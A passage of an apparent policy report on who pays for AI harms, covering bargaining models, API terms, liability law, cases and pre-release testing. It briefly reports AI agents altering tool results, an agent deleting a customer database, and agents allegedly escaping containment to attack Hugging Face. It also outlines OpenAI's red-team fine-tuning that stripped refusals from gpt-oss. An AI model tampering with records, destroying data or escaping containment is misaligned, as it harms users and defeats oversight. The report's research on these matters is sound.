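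The models also differ in when payment is agreed. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties agree on how to split the revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that leaves the work to the deployer keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, the parties bargain after the developer invests, and a developer that leaves more work undone receives a lower fee. The developer therefore doesn't cut back even when a floor exceeds the deployers' target.

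Both kinds of deployer probably exist. A bank with its own safety standard might test and correct any AI model until its chatbot meets that standard, as in Tsoy's model. A small toymaker might add the same short list of instructions to any AI model it buys, as in the backfiring game. With the second kind of deployer, a regulator can avoid the problem by setting the floor above products' current safety level, or by adding a floor for the developer.

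### When moving liability changes only the fee

Tsoy finds that a developer will not necessarily take more care if the law only moves existing liability for accidents from deployers to the developer.

Suppose a deployer pays a fee of $300 and expects to pay $100 for accidents, for a total of $400. A new law makes the developer pay $40 of the expected $100, so the developer raises its fee to $340. The deployer still pays $400 ($340 plus $60), and the developer still has $300 left after paying for accidents. Under either rule, a safety improvement that prevents $10 of losses is worth $10 to the two together, and they divide that gain in the same way. Safety work and profits therefore stay the same.

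In this version of the model, the developer and deployer bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety work, so the developer can insist on a minimum amount of that work. Under these assumptions, a law that divides fault between them would mainly change prices. Colorado's 2026 law divides fault this way for some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

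The result is different if the law makes the developer pay for harm that neither party paid for before. A safety improvement then saves the two firms more money, which encourages investment. But the new liability also makes the product less profitable, so they sell less of it and have less reason to invest. The first effect is stronger if safety training can prevent most of the accidents, but the second may be stronger if the developer must also pay for many accidents that training can't prevent.

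Firms can also use contracts to choose who pays for accidents, but their choice isn't always efficient. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) models a firm whose customers face different accident risks. If the riskier customers gain less from the product overall, the firm accepts liability in its contract and invests efficiently in safety. If they gain more, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little.

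The likely reason is that the firm can charge only what its least eager customer is willing to pay. If that customer rarely has accidents, a promise to pay for accidents barely raises the price the firm can charge, but the firm would also have to pay for its riskier customers' accidents. An AI developer could face the same problem if its heaviest users both gain the most from its model and have the most accidents.

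Liability also affects how carefully people check an AI system's answers. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the developer or the operator should pay when a system confidently gives a false answer. They find that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. A doctor who can recognise a false diagnosis might check more carefully when liable, but liability achieves little if checking is so difficult that the doctor still wouldn't do it. The best rule may therefore change as the technology develops.

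### Harm that nobody in the chain pays for

The bargaining argument covers only losses that fall on the developer or a deployer, not harm to strangers whom neither has to compensate. The effort formula for lenders can include such harm. Let u be the share of the harm that nobody in the chain pays for. As before, s is the developer's share of the remaining loss, and v is the fraction of its effort that deployers see and pay for. The developer then chooses

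e = (1 − u)(s + (1 − s)v)L/c

With L = 100 and c = 200, the best effort for society is 0.5.

| Unpaid share of harm (u) | Developer's share of the rest (s) | Effort deployers see and pay for (v) | Developer's effort (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 100% | no effect | 0.10 |

If deployers know exactly how safe the AI model is, moving half of the liability to the developer has no effect, as in Tsoy's model, but if they know nothing about its safety, the same change raises effort from 0 to 0.25. Tsoy assumes that deployers know how safe the AI model is, as do Laufer and colleagues, so neither of their models includes this benefit of developer liability. The formula leaves out bargaining power, which would reduce the developer's reward even if deployers were fully informed.

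When no one in the chain pays for 80% of the harm, neither dividing the remaining 20% differently nor giving deployers better information can raise effort above 0.1. Raising it further requires either making someone in the chain pay for more of the harm, for example by giving victims a right to sue, or requiring the safety work directly.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that deployers check the work of AI agents too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of failures to society. It adds that one deployer's checking produces tools and knowledge that others benefit from without paying.

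In an appendix, Tsoy finds that uncompensated harm to consumers may lower the best level of safety work if much of that harm can't be prevented. Safety work reduces deployers' costs, which leads them to sell more, and more use can mean more accidents. This finding concerns only the amount of safety work. If a product causes a lot of harm that training can't prevent, a regulator could instead tax or limit its use.

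### Firms that cannot pay

A deployer with few assets can escape part of its liability even if the law holds it fully responsible. Suppose it owns $1 million and could cause $10 million of harm to strangers. A fix to the AI model that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point prevents $100,000 of expected harm but saves the deployer only $10,000. If the fix costs $50,000, the deployer won't pay the developer enough to cover the cost.

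Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study who should be liable when users of a product harm other people. They explain that if users can pay for all the harm they cause, making users alone liable is more efficient than making the manufacturer liable. Users then take proper care and are willing to pay for safety features. The product's price plus the user's expected liability also equals its true cost to society, so people buy the right amount.

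If users can't pay all the damages, the manufacturer should pay the rest. In the example, the deployer would pay $1 million and the developer $9 million. The fix would then save the developer $90,000 in expected damages, so it would be worth making. The deployer would still have only $1 million to lose and might use the product carelessly.

This rule works best when users are alike. According to Hay and Spier, it can distort safety choices when some users are richer than others. It can also distort sales when the users who value a product most are more or less likely than others to cause harm with it. In either case, it may be better to make only the users liable. AI deployers range from large banks to individual programmers, so these exceptions could be common.

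The developer couldn't pay for the largest possible accidents either. An article in Lawfare calls this AI's judgment-proof problem and argues that competition to release powerful AI models first makes it worse. If an accident would cost $1 trillion and the whole chain could pay only $100 billion, then u is 90%, and the firms' incentive to prevent it is at most a tenth of what it should be, however liability is divided between them.

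Such a rare disaster also falls outside Tsoy's model, in which accident costs fall smoothly as developers add training data.

### How developers choose between open and closed release

Both safety models assume a fixed method of distributing the developer's AI model, except in an appendix where Tsoy lets deployers use an open-weight model instead. In that case, no fee rewards the developer's safety work, and the deployer's product can end up less safe. Other researchers have modelled how developers choose to release their models, but leave out safety risks.

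*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a scale ω from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The developer receives a share δ(1 − ω) + εω of the final product's value, where δ is the share it could earn through fees and ε measures the gain to its reputation from being open. If δ is 50% and ε is 10%, a closed developer receives half of any increase in the product's value and a fully open one receives a tenth. If part of that value comes from safety, fully opening the AI model cuts the developer's reward for safety work by four-fifths.

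Opening an AI model also benefits the developer, who no longer pays to run the model for every deployer, and lets deployers improve the product more cheaply. Qiu and colleagues find that developers tend to open weaker AI models and keep strong ones closed, because strong models earn high fees without much further work by deployers. A difference in testing between open and closed models may therefore reflect only their difference in strength.

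*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds competition over time. A developer chooses its fee and how open to be, and a rival enters the market in a second period. Openness covers documentation, tools and licences as well as weights. It makes the developer's AI model easier to adapt, which brings in more business, but it also makes the rival's easier to adopt later. Experience, by contrast, makes switching less likely, because a deployer that has used one AI model a lot has learned how to adapt it.

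The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is. If it is worth little, the developer charges a high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period, a strategy Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". If experience is worth more, the developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer ("Defend"). If it is worth even more, the developer charges a low fee and becomes more open again, relying on the deployer's experience to stop it from leaving ("Dominate").

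In one of the paper's numerical examples, openness can range from 0 to 1.5. The formulas give 1.5 under Harvest, about 0.3 when the developer first switches to Defend, and 1.1 when it first switches to Dominate.

A rule that requires full openness can backfire when the developer would otherwise choose Dominate. Near the top of the example's range, where a measure of the value of experience is 0.26, the developer would choose an openness of 1.4 and a fee of 0.5. If the rule forces openness up to 1.5, the developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises the fee to 2.5 before the deployer leaves. The deployer then does 42% less work adapting the AI model in the first period. The entrant's AI model becomes easier to adapt in the second period, but that gain is too small to make up for the loss.

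This "openness trap" depends heavily on the assumptions. It can disappear if the deployer can also apply its experience to the rival's AI model. According to Qiu and colleagues, an earlier version of the work assumed a fixed level of openness and found instead that partial openness could leave everyone worse off than none.

Xu and colleagues don't examine how the Harvest strategy might affect safety. A developer that expects to lose the deployer has no later fees to protect, so it loses little if faults appear after the first period. Under Dominate, the developer is also fairly open, but most of its income from the deployer comes later, so it has more reason to prevent faults that would drive the deployer away.

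## Who pays for AI harm under contracts, statutes and court rulings

When a deployer signs up for API access, it accepts the developer's standard business terms, which settle how the two companies divide losses between themselves. These terms can't take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to them, so statutes and court rulings decide who must compensate that person.

### What the standard terms promise

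Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, shows the same exceptions in the January 2026 version. Google sells businesses access to its Gemini models through Google Cloud, which also caps liability at 12 months of fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap*.

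| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes a customer | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees | Generally 12 months of fees |
| Third-party claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Third-party claims the deployer covers | Its inputs and data, and use that breaks the rules | Its own application, its content, and use that breaks the agreement | Includes breaches of the use rules |

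In all three cases, the developer's indemnity for AI covers claims over intellectual property, including patents and copyright, but not claims over injuries, defamation or bad advice. Google Cloud offers two such indemnities, one for claims about the data it used to train a model and one for claims about the model's output.

Deployers get few other promises. In its agreement, OpenAI guarantees that the service will broadly match its documentation, but otherwise supplies it "as is". Anthropic does not guarantee that its service is accurate or fit for any particular purpose. Deployers must decide whether an output suits their product and whether a person should review it first. They must also warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

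New Century's buy-back promises gave mortgage investors more protection on paper. An AI developer could similarly promise that it had run certain safety tests before release and agree to pay if it hadn't, but these standard terms contain no such promise.

Developers will keep a risk under some conditions, as the copyright indemnity shows. The developer chose the training data and the deployer can't inspect it, so the developer is better placed to prevent losses from copyright claims. The same argument applies to dangerous faults in a model. However, injuries also depend heavily on what the deployer builds, which may be one reason developers don't cover them.

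The indemnity also gives deployers a reason to be careful. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses protection for a model's output if it disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features, altered the output, or combined the output with another company's product. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* include a Google clause that covers only paid use and excludes output the customer keeps using after a rights holder complains. Many deployers modify outputs or combine them with other software, so even the copyright protection may be narrower than it first appears.

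OpenAI and Anthropic also require business customers to take disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. If a deployer proves in arbitration that a model was badly tested, other deployers may never hear about it. Developers therefore have less reason to worry that poor testing will damage their reputation.

### A $5 million claim against a small deployer

Suppose a deployer pays $200,000 a year for API access and sells a home-repair chatbot. The chatbot tells a customer that a live wire is safe to touch, and a court values the resulting injury at $5 million. The table applies the standard terms to several versions of this case and leaves out legal costs.

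| What happens | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wins against the deployer, and the developer broke no promise to the deployer | $0 | $5m |
| The customer wins against the deployer, which proves that the developer broke their contract | At most $0.2m | At least $4.8m |
| The customer wins against the developer, and OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity applies in full | $0 | $5m |
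| The customer wins against the developer, and Anthropic's customer indemnity does not apply | $5m | $0 |
| A copyright owner wins $5m from the deployer, and no exclusion applies | $5m | $0 |

The second row assumes that OpenAI's exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct doesn't apply. Even the $0.2 million is uncertain, because the deployer must find a promise the developer broke. The developer may also argue that money the deployer paid to an injured customer is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude.

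The third and fourth rows differ because OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes the deployer cover claims related to its own application, even if it followed every rule, while Anthropic's deployers cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks specified rules. Lawyers could still argue over what "related to" means, since every chatbot answer responds to an input. California courts also tend to read broad indemnities narrowly when the company seeking protection was actively negligent, so OpenAI might not recover the full amount.

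Neither company's cap applies to indemnities, so the deployer could owe far more than it paid in fees. If the deployer had only $1 million, the developer would have to pay the other $4 million in the third row, while in the first row the injured customer would not receive it.

When the cap applies, it works like a small first-loss slice. The developer pays at most the first $200,000, or 4% of the loss, and gains nothing by making a serious accident less severe. In the effort formula, with L = 100 and c = 200, a developer that bears 4% of the loss and gets no reward from deployers for its care chooses an effort of 0.02 instead of 0.5.

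The cap also depends on what a deployer pays the developer rather than on the harm its product could cause. A toymaker that pays $2,000 a year can recover at most $2,000, although its product could hurt a child as badly as a larger customer's could. But the caps add up when one fault affects many deployers. If 1,000 deployers each paid $200,000 a year and all proved a breach, the developer could owe them $200 million, a full year's revenue from that group.

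### Government buyers, pre-release products and agents

Some buyers get better terms. In April 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, approved a government version of OpenAI's agreement. It keeps the 12-month cap but lifts it for injuries or deaths caused by OpenAI's negligence. It also removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. The agreement shows that OpenAI can sell its models without these protections. The government may not have bargained harder than other customers, though, because federal law generally bars agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses.

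Developers keep less risk for products they haven't finished testing. OpenAI's agreement excludes all liability for beta services, and its indemnities don't cover them. Google Cloud gives no indemnity for pre-release products and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower, with exceptions such as injury or death caused by negligence. These terms give deployers useful warning that a product is less reliable. But they also let a developer release a product early with little contractual liability and learn about its faults from customers.

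Recent changes to standard terms make customers responsible for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or making payments. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its use restrictions to agents in October 2026 and required customers to indemnify it for breaches involving them. Customers can prevent some accidents by supervising agents, but supervision can't reveal a fault that the developer found in testing and never disclosed.

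A deployer may also struggle to prove what went wrong. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that the records a customer needs may belong to the company it is claiming against. Agents can also tamper with records. In one investigation the paper cites, agents had altered the results returned by their software tools in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, the chief executive promised a refund, but the customer had no automatic right to compensation.

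### Licences for open-weight models

A developer that gives away a model's weights usually promises even less. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard licence for free software. The licence provides the model "as is" and excludes liability for damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise or the developer agrees to it in writing. A liability cap of 12 months of fees would make no difference because there are no fees. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which also excludes warranties and liability.

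Neither licence makes an ordinary user indemnify the developer. But under Apache 2.0, a deployer that offers its customers a warranty is solely responsible for it and must protect the model's contributors from any resulting claims.

Meta's licence for its Llama models passes risk to anyone who accepts it by excluding warranties and requiring them to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. The licence and use policy also forbid certain harmful uses.

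An indemnity from an open-weight user may be worth little, because Meta may not know who that user is and an individual programmer couldn't pay a $5 million judgment. The person harmed by the model hasn't accepted the licence, so in principle they can still sue Meta. They would find it hard to show that Meta owed them a duty of care and that the original model, rather than someone's later changes to it, caused the harm.

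### American law beyond the contract

Contract law limits how far a developer can protect itself. California law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe, and the state's Civil Code bars contracts that excuse a company from its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a clause that limited damages but did not rule out liability altogether. So a developer couldn't rely on its 12-month cap if it deliberately harmed a customer. Careless testing is harder for a deployer to challenge, because the harm it causes is rarely deliberate.

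An injured person who never signed a contract can sue the developer for negligence. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and caused the harm. Courts compare the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm it could prevent. This gives a developer reason to run an inexpensive test for a serious danger, provided it expects a victim could prove the failure in court.

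A company can't necessarily defend itself by saying that its AI system behaved unpredictably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can be liable if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if exactly how it happened was not. Reports of AI agents taking destructive actions that nobody authorised therefore make it harder for the next company to call such an action unforeseeable. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't at fault or that someone else caused the harm.

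Negligence law can also discourage some testing. If a developer finds a fault and releases the model anyway, its test records may become evidence against it. A developer that never tested for the fault has no such records, although a court may find that it should have tested. The incentive to test is strongest where courts know which tests careful developers normally run.

Under product liability law, a victim can sometimes win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. American courts don't yet agree on when software counts as a product. A component supplier faces liability if its component is defective. It can also face liability for a sound component if it plays a substantial part in integrating it into someone else's product and the integration makes that product defective.

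This rule could discourage an AI developer from working closely with deployers. Suppose a developer helps a toymaker add filters for children, and the toy still gives dangerous advice. The developer has taken more care than one that only supplied API access, but a victim can more easily argue that it took part in the toy's design. A developer that only supplied access could still face a claim that its model was defective, but it would have a better chance of blaming the toymaker.

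Purely financial losses usually fall outside American product liability law. If an AI agent sends a deployer's money to the wrong account, what the deployer can recover will normally depend on its contract and the contract's liability cap. A stranger who is physically injured has a better chance of avoiding those limits.

Few American statutes directly require safety work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessments of those risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes on average in the first half of 2026. The Act makes testing more visible to outsiders but doesn't set a standard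 that a model must pass. It also covers only disasters, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

### Cases that test developers' exposure

When an AI system gives a customer false information, a court may hold the deployer responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The award was only about C$800, and the passenger did not need to find out who had built the software.

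A supplier can face a claim too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused the software company Workday of discrimination through the screening tools it sells to employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated. The ruling rests on employment law, so it may offer little help to someone injured by a chatbot.

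*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing whether a developer is liable for another company's AI product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She argued that Google had supplied a component of the product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and found it plausible that Google had substantially helped build Google's models into the app.

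Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, before any trial on Google's role. The case shows that a component claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but not that the claim will succeed against a developer. Google also had unusually close ties to Character, whose founders had worked on related technology at Google. Google later rehired them and licensed their company's technology. A developer that sells API access to thousands of unrelated customers has a much weaker connection to each product.

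A developer that runs its own product has no separate deployer to blame. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. The suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including one in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

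No court has yet ruled on those allegations. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face's platform. A developer can't easily pass on this kind of risk, because the harm can happen during testing, before any deployer has paid for the model. A ruling on what safeguards OpenAI should have used could also influence what courts expect of developers that sell through deployers.

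Anthropic's warning to investors about legal claims over its agents is weak evidence of how likely such claims are to succeed. Companies have good reason to list many risks before selling shares, because investors may sue over an omitted risk.

### The EU's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act requires some testing regardless of who would bear the loss. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, tell deployers about a model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

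The Act allows the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, 3% of its revenue for the year would be nearly $1 billion. A fine that large is a far stronger incentive than a 12-month cap with one deployer, provided the Commission can detect poor testing and is willing to punish it. But the fines don't compensate injured people, and the Act gives them no right to damages.

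Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. A developer doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for deployers if it releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights and certain other information. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Llama's licence probably doesn't qualify because it restricts some uses and requires very large companies to ask Meta for separate permission.

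A deployer that modifies a model can become a developer under the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the deployer would need to use more than 10²⁵ to modify it. Its duties as a developer would then cover only its changes.

Most fine-tuning uses far less computing power, yet Williams and colleagues reported that it can weaken a model's safety training. A small firm could therefore make a model more dangerous without taking on a developer's duties under the Act. Other EU rules may still apply to the firm's product, but the original developer has no duty to test every later version.

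### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a direct claim. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The directive treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't compensate a business for its own losses, so a deployer that loses a database must still rely on its contract.

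An injured person can sue both the manufacturer of a product and the maker of a defective component that caused the harm. If an AI teddy bear told a child how to light matches and the child suffered burns, the family could sue the toymaker. The family could also sue the model's developer if they showed that a defect in the model had made the bear unsafe. The developer could defend itself by proving that the toy's design or the toymaker's instructions were at fault.

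Neither company could use a contract to limit what it owed the family. If both were liable, the family could collect the full amount from either. If the damages were $5 million and the toymaker had only $1 million, the family could collect all $5 million from the developer, which might then recover at most $1 million from the toymaker. This result is close to Hay and Spier's rule for users who can't pay in full.

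An indemnity in the contract between the two companies could still return the whole loss to the toymaker, if the toymaker had enough money to pay. Tsoy's argument about fees would then apply, and moving liability to the developer might change only the price of access. The directive therefore encourages careful testing most when deployers are small or victims would otherwise go unpaid.

Victims also get help proving their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. This partly addresses the problem Hua and colleagues describe, that the developer controls the records.

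A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what experts could have found, not on what the developer knew. Skipping a well-known safety test therefore doesn't help the developer's case, which removes one reason to avoid looking for faults.

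The form of release also affects how long a developer remains responsible. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A company that can still update its software may also be liable for defects that later updates introduce, or that it fails to fix with necessary safety updates. A developer that provides access through an API keeps that control, but an open-weight developer can't make anyone install a corrected version, so its responsibility for later faults is less clear.

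The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer may be liable but the software's author is not. A hobbyist who shares a small model would probably qualify for the exemption. A company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services might not, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Developers of open-weight models won't know how much of this risk they have kept until courts decide where commercial activity begins.

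## What AI developers test before release, by form of distribution

Developers give up the most control over a model when they publish its weights. If passing on risk makes them careless, we would expect them to test open-weight models less than hosted ones, which stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Safety documents from 2026 seem to fit this prediction only partly. The companies whose main models had public weights reported almost no tests for serious dangers, but one company with a hosted model reported just as few, and OpenAI gave its open-weight model an extra kind of test because it could never recall the model after release.

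### Nine companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The area called risk assessment covers six practices:

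- testing for dangerous capabilities
- using methods that bring those capabilities out
- running controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm
- having independent experts review the company's tests
- letting outsiders test the model before release
- paying outsiders who find faults

The table lists each company's risk assessment grade and what the company reported about its main model. "Weapons" means biological and chemical weapons, "AI research" means the ability to speed up AI development, and "misalignment" covers signs that a model might deceive its developer or work against it. The second column is not from the index, which does not sort models by form of release.

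| Model | Release | Dangers with published tests | Outside testers before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Hosted | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | UK government institute | C+ |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Hosted | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | C+ |
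| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Hosted | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Hosted | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | D+ |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Hosted | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception | None named | D- |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Hosted | None | None named | F |
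| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | Open | None | None named | F |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Open | None described | None | F |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Open | None | None named | F |

All three open-weight models come from Chinese or European companies that failed, while every American company in the table has a hosted model. Alibaba, the only company outside the United States with a hosted model, reported no more than the others. The table therefore can't separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of a company's home country.

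Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. It also indicated that it had run a final round of safety tests, but it published no details. Its technical report lists a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws in real software. Z.ai presented this score as a measure of ability, whereas Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the cyberattack risk of Claude Opus 4.7.

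None of the nine companies, including those with the best grades, reported either a controlled trial with people for the model in the table or an independent review of its own safety tests. Anthropic had run such trials for its previous model, Opus 4.6.

### Disclosure by open and hosted developers

Open-weight developers did better in an index from the year before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers assembled reports for the other six from public information. Two people independently scored every answer. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which added almost ten points on average.

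The five companies with an open-weight main model averaged about 50 points, and the eight with a hosted one averaged about 35. The open group's average is higher because IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs scored 66. The three best-known open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30.

The gaps are wider on the questions closest to safety testing. The next table shows the companies' average scores on questions about risks and about mitigations, the measures developers take to reduce them.

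| Developers | Risk questions satisfied | Mitigation questions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Open: IBM, AI21 Labs | 80% | 70% |
| Open: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | 13% | 7% |
| Hosted: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 47% | 67% |
| Hosted: Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral, Writer, xAI | 16% | 24% |

Both forms of release include companies that disclose a lot and companies that disclose almost nothing. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs had open-weight models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had hosted ones.

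A company's customers seem to matter more than its form of release. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it wants evidence about the model's training data, dangers and safeguards. In the effort formula, these customers raise v, the share of a developer's care that buyers see and pay for. Passing risk to a well-informed deployer might therefore make a developer more open about its testing. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

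Both indices are based mainly on what companies disclose. They also cover only one main model per company, so they leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, the open-weight models of two companies better known for hosted ones. Comparing open and hosted models from the same company removes many differences in funding, staff and management.

### How OpenAI tested a model it could not recall

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the best-documented case. OpenAI tested the standard version's capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It stayed below OpenAI's "High" level in all three areas. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

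Attackers can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and OpenAI can't then cut off their access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore also addresses whether an attacker could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the High level, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI's own researchers played the attacker. They imagined someone with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The work had two stages:

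1. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. It kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, it learned to search the web and to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory instructions. For hacking, it practised on security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

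The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models performed about equally on four more tests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run. The altered model also scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, even after this training.

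Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities but tested other open-weight models without such training, so their comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added to existing dangers. However, they didn't train gpt-oss for self-improvement, because they thought it was far from High and that a little more training would not bring it much closer.

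OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the study before release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One recommendation was to recheck a test of whether models could spot errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI says it adopted nine recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight.

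In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. When METR asked what results would place a model at the High level, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them. METR therefore could not judge how close the model had come to the High level, although it could judge how thoroughly OpenAI had tested it.

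The next table compares this work with the tests of GPT-5.5, a hosted model from 2026, as the Future of Life Institute describes them.

| | gpt-oss-120b (open) | GPT-5.5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misalignment |
| Attacker's extra training | Removed refusals, then raised biology and hacking skills | Outside testers received versions that refused less |
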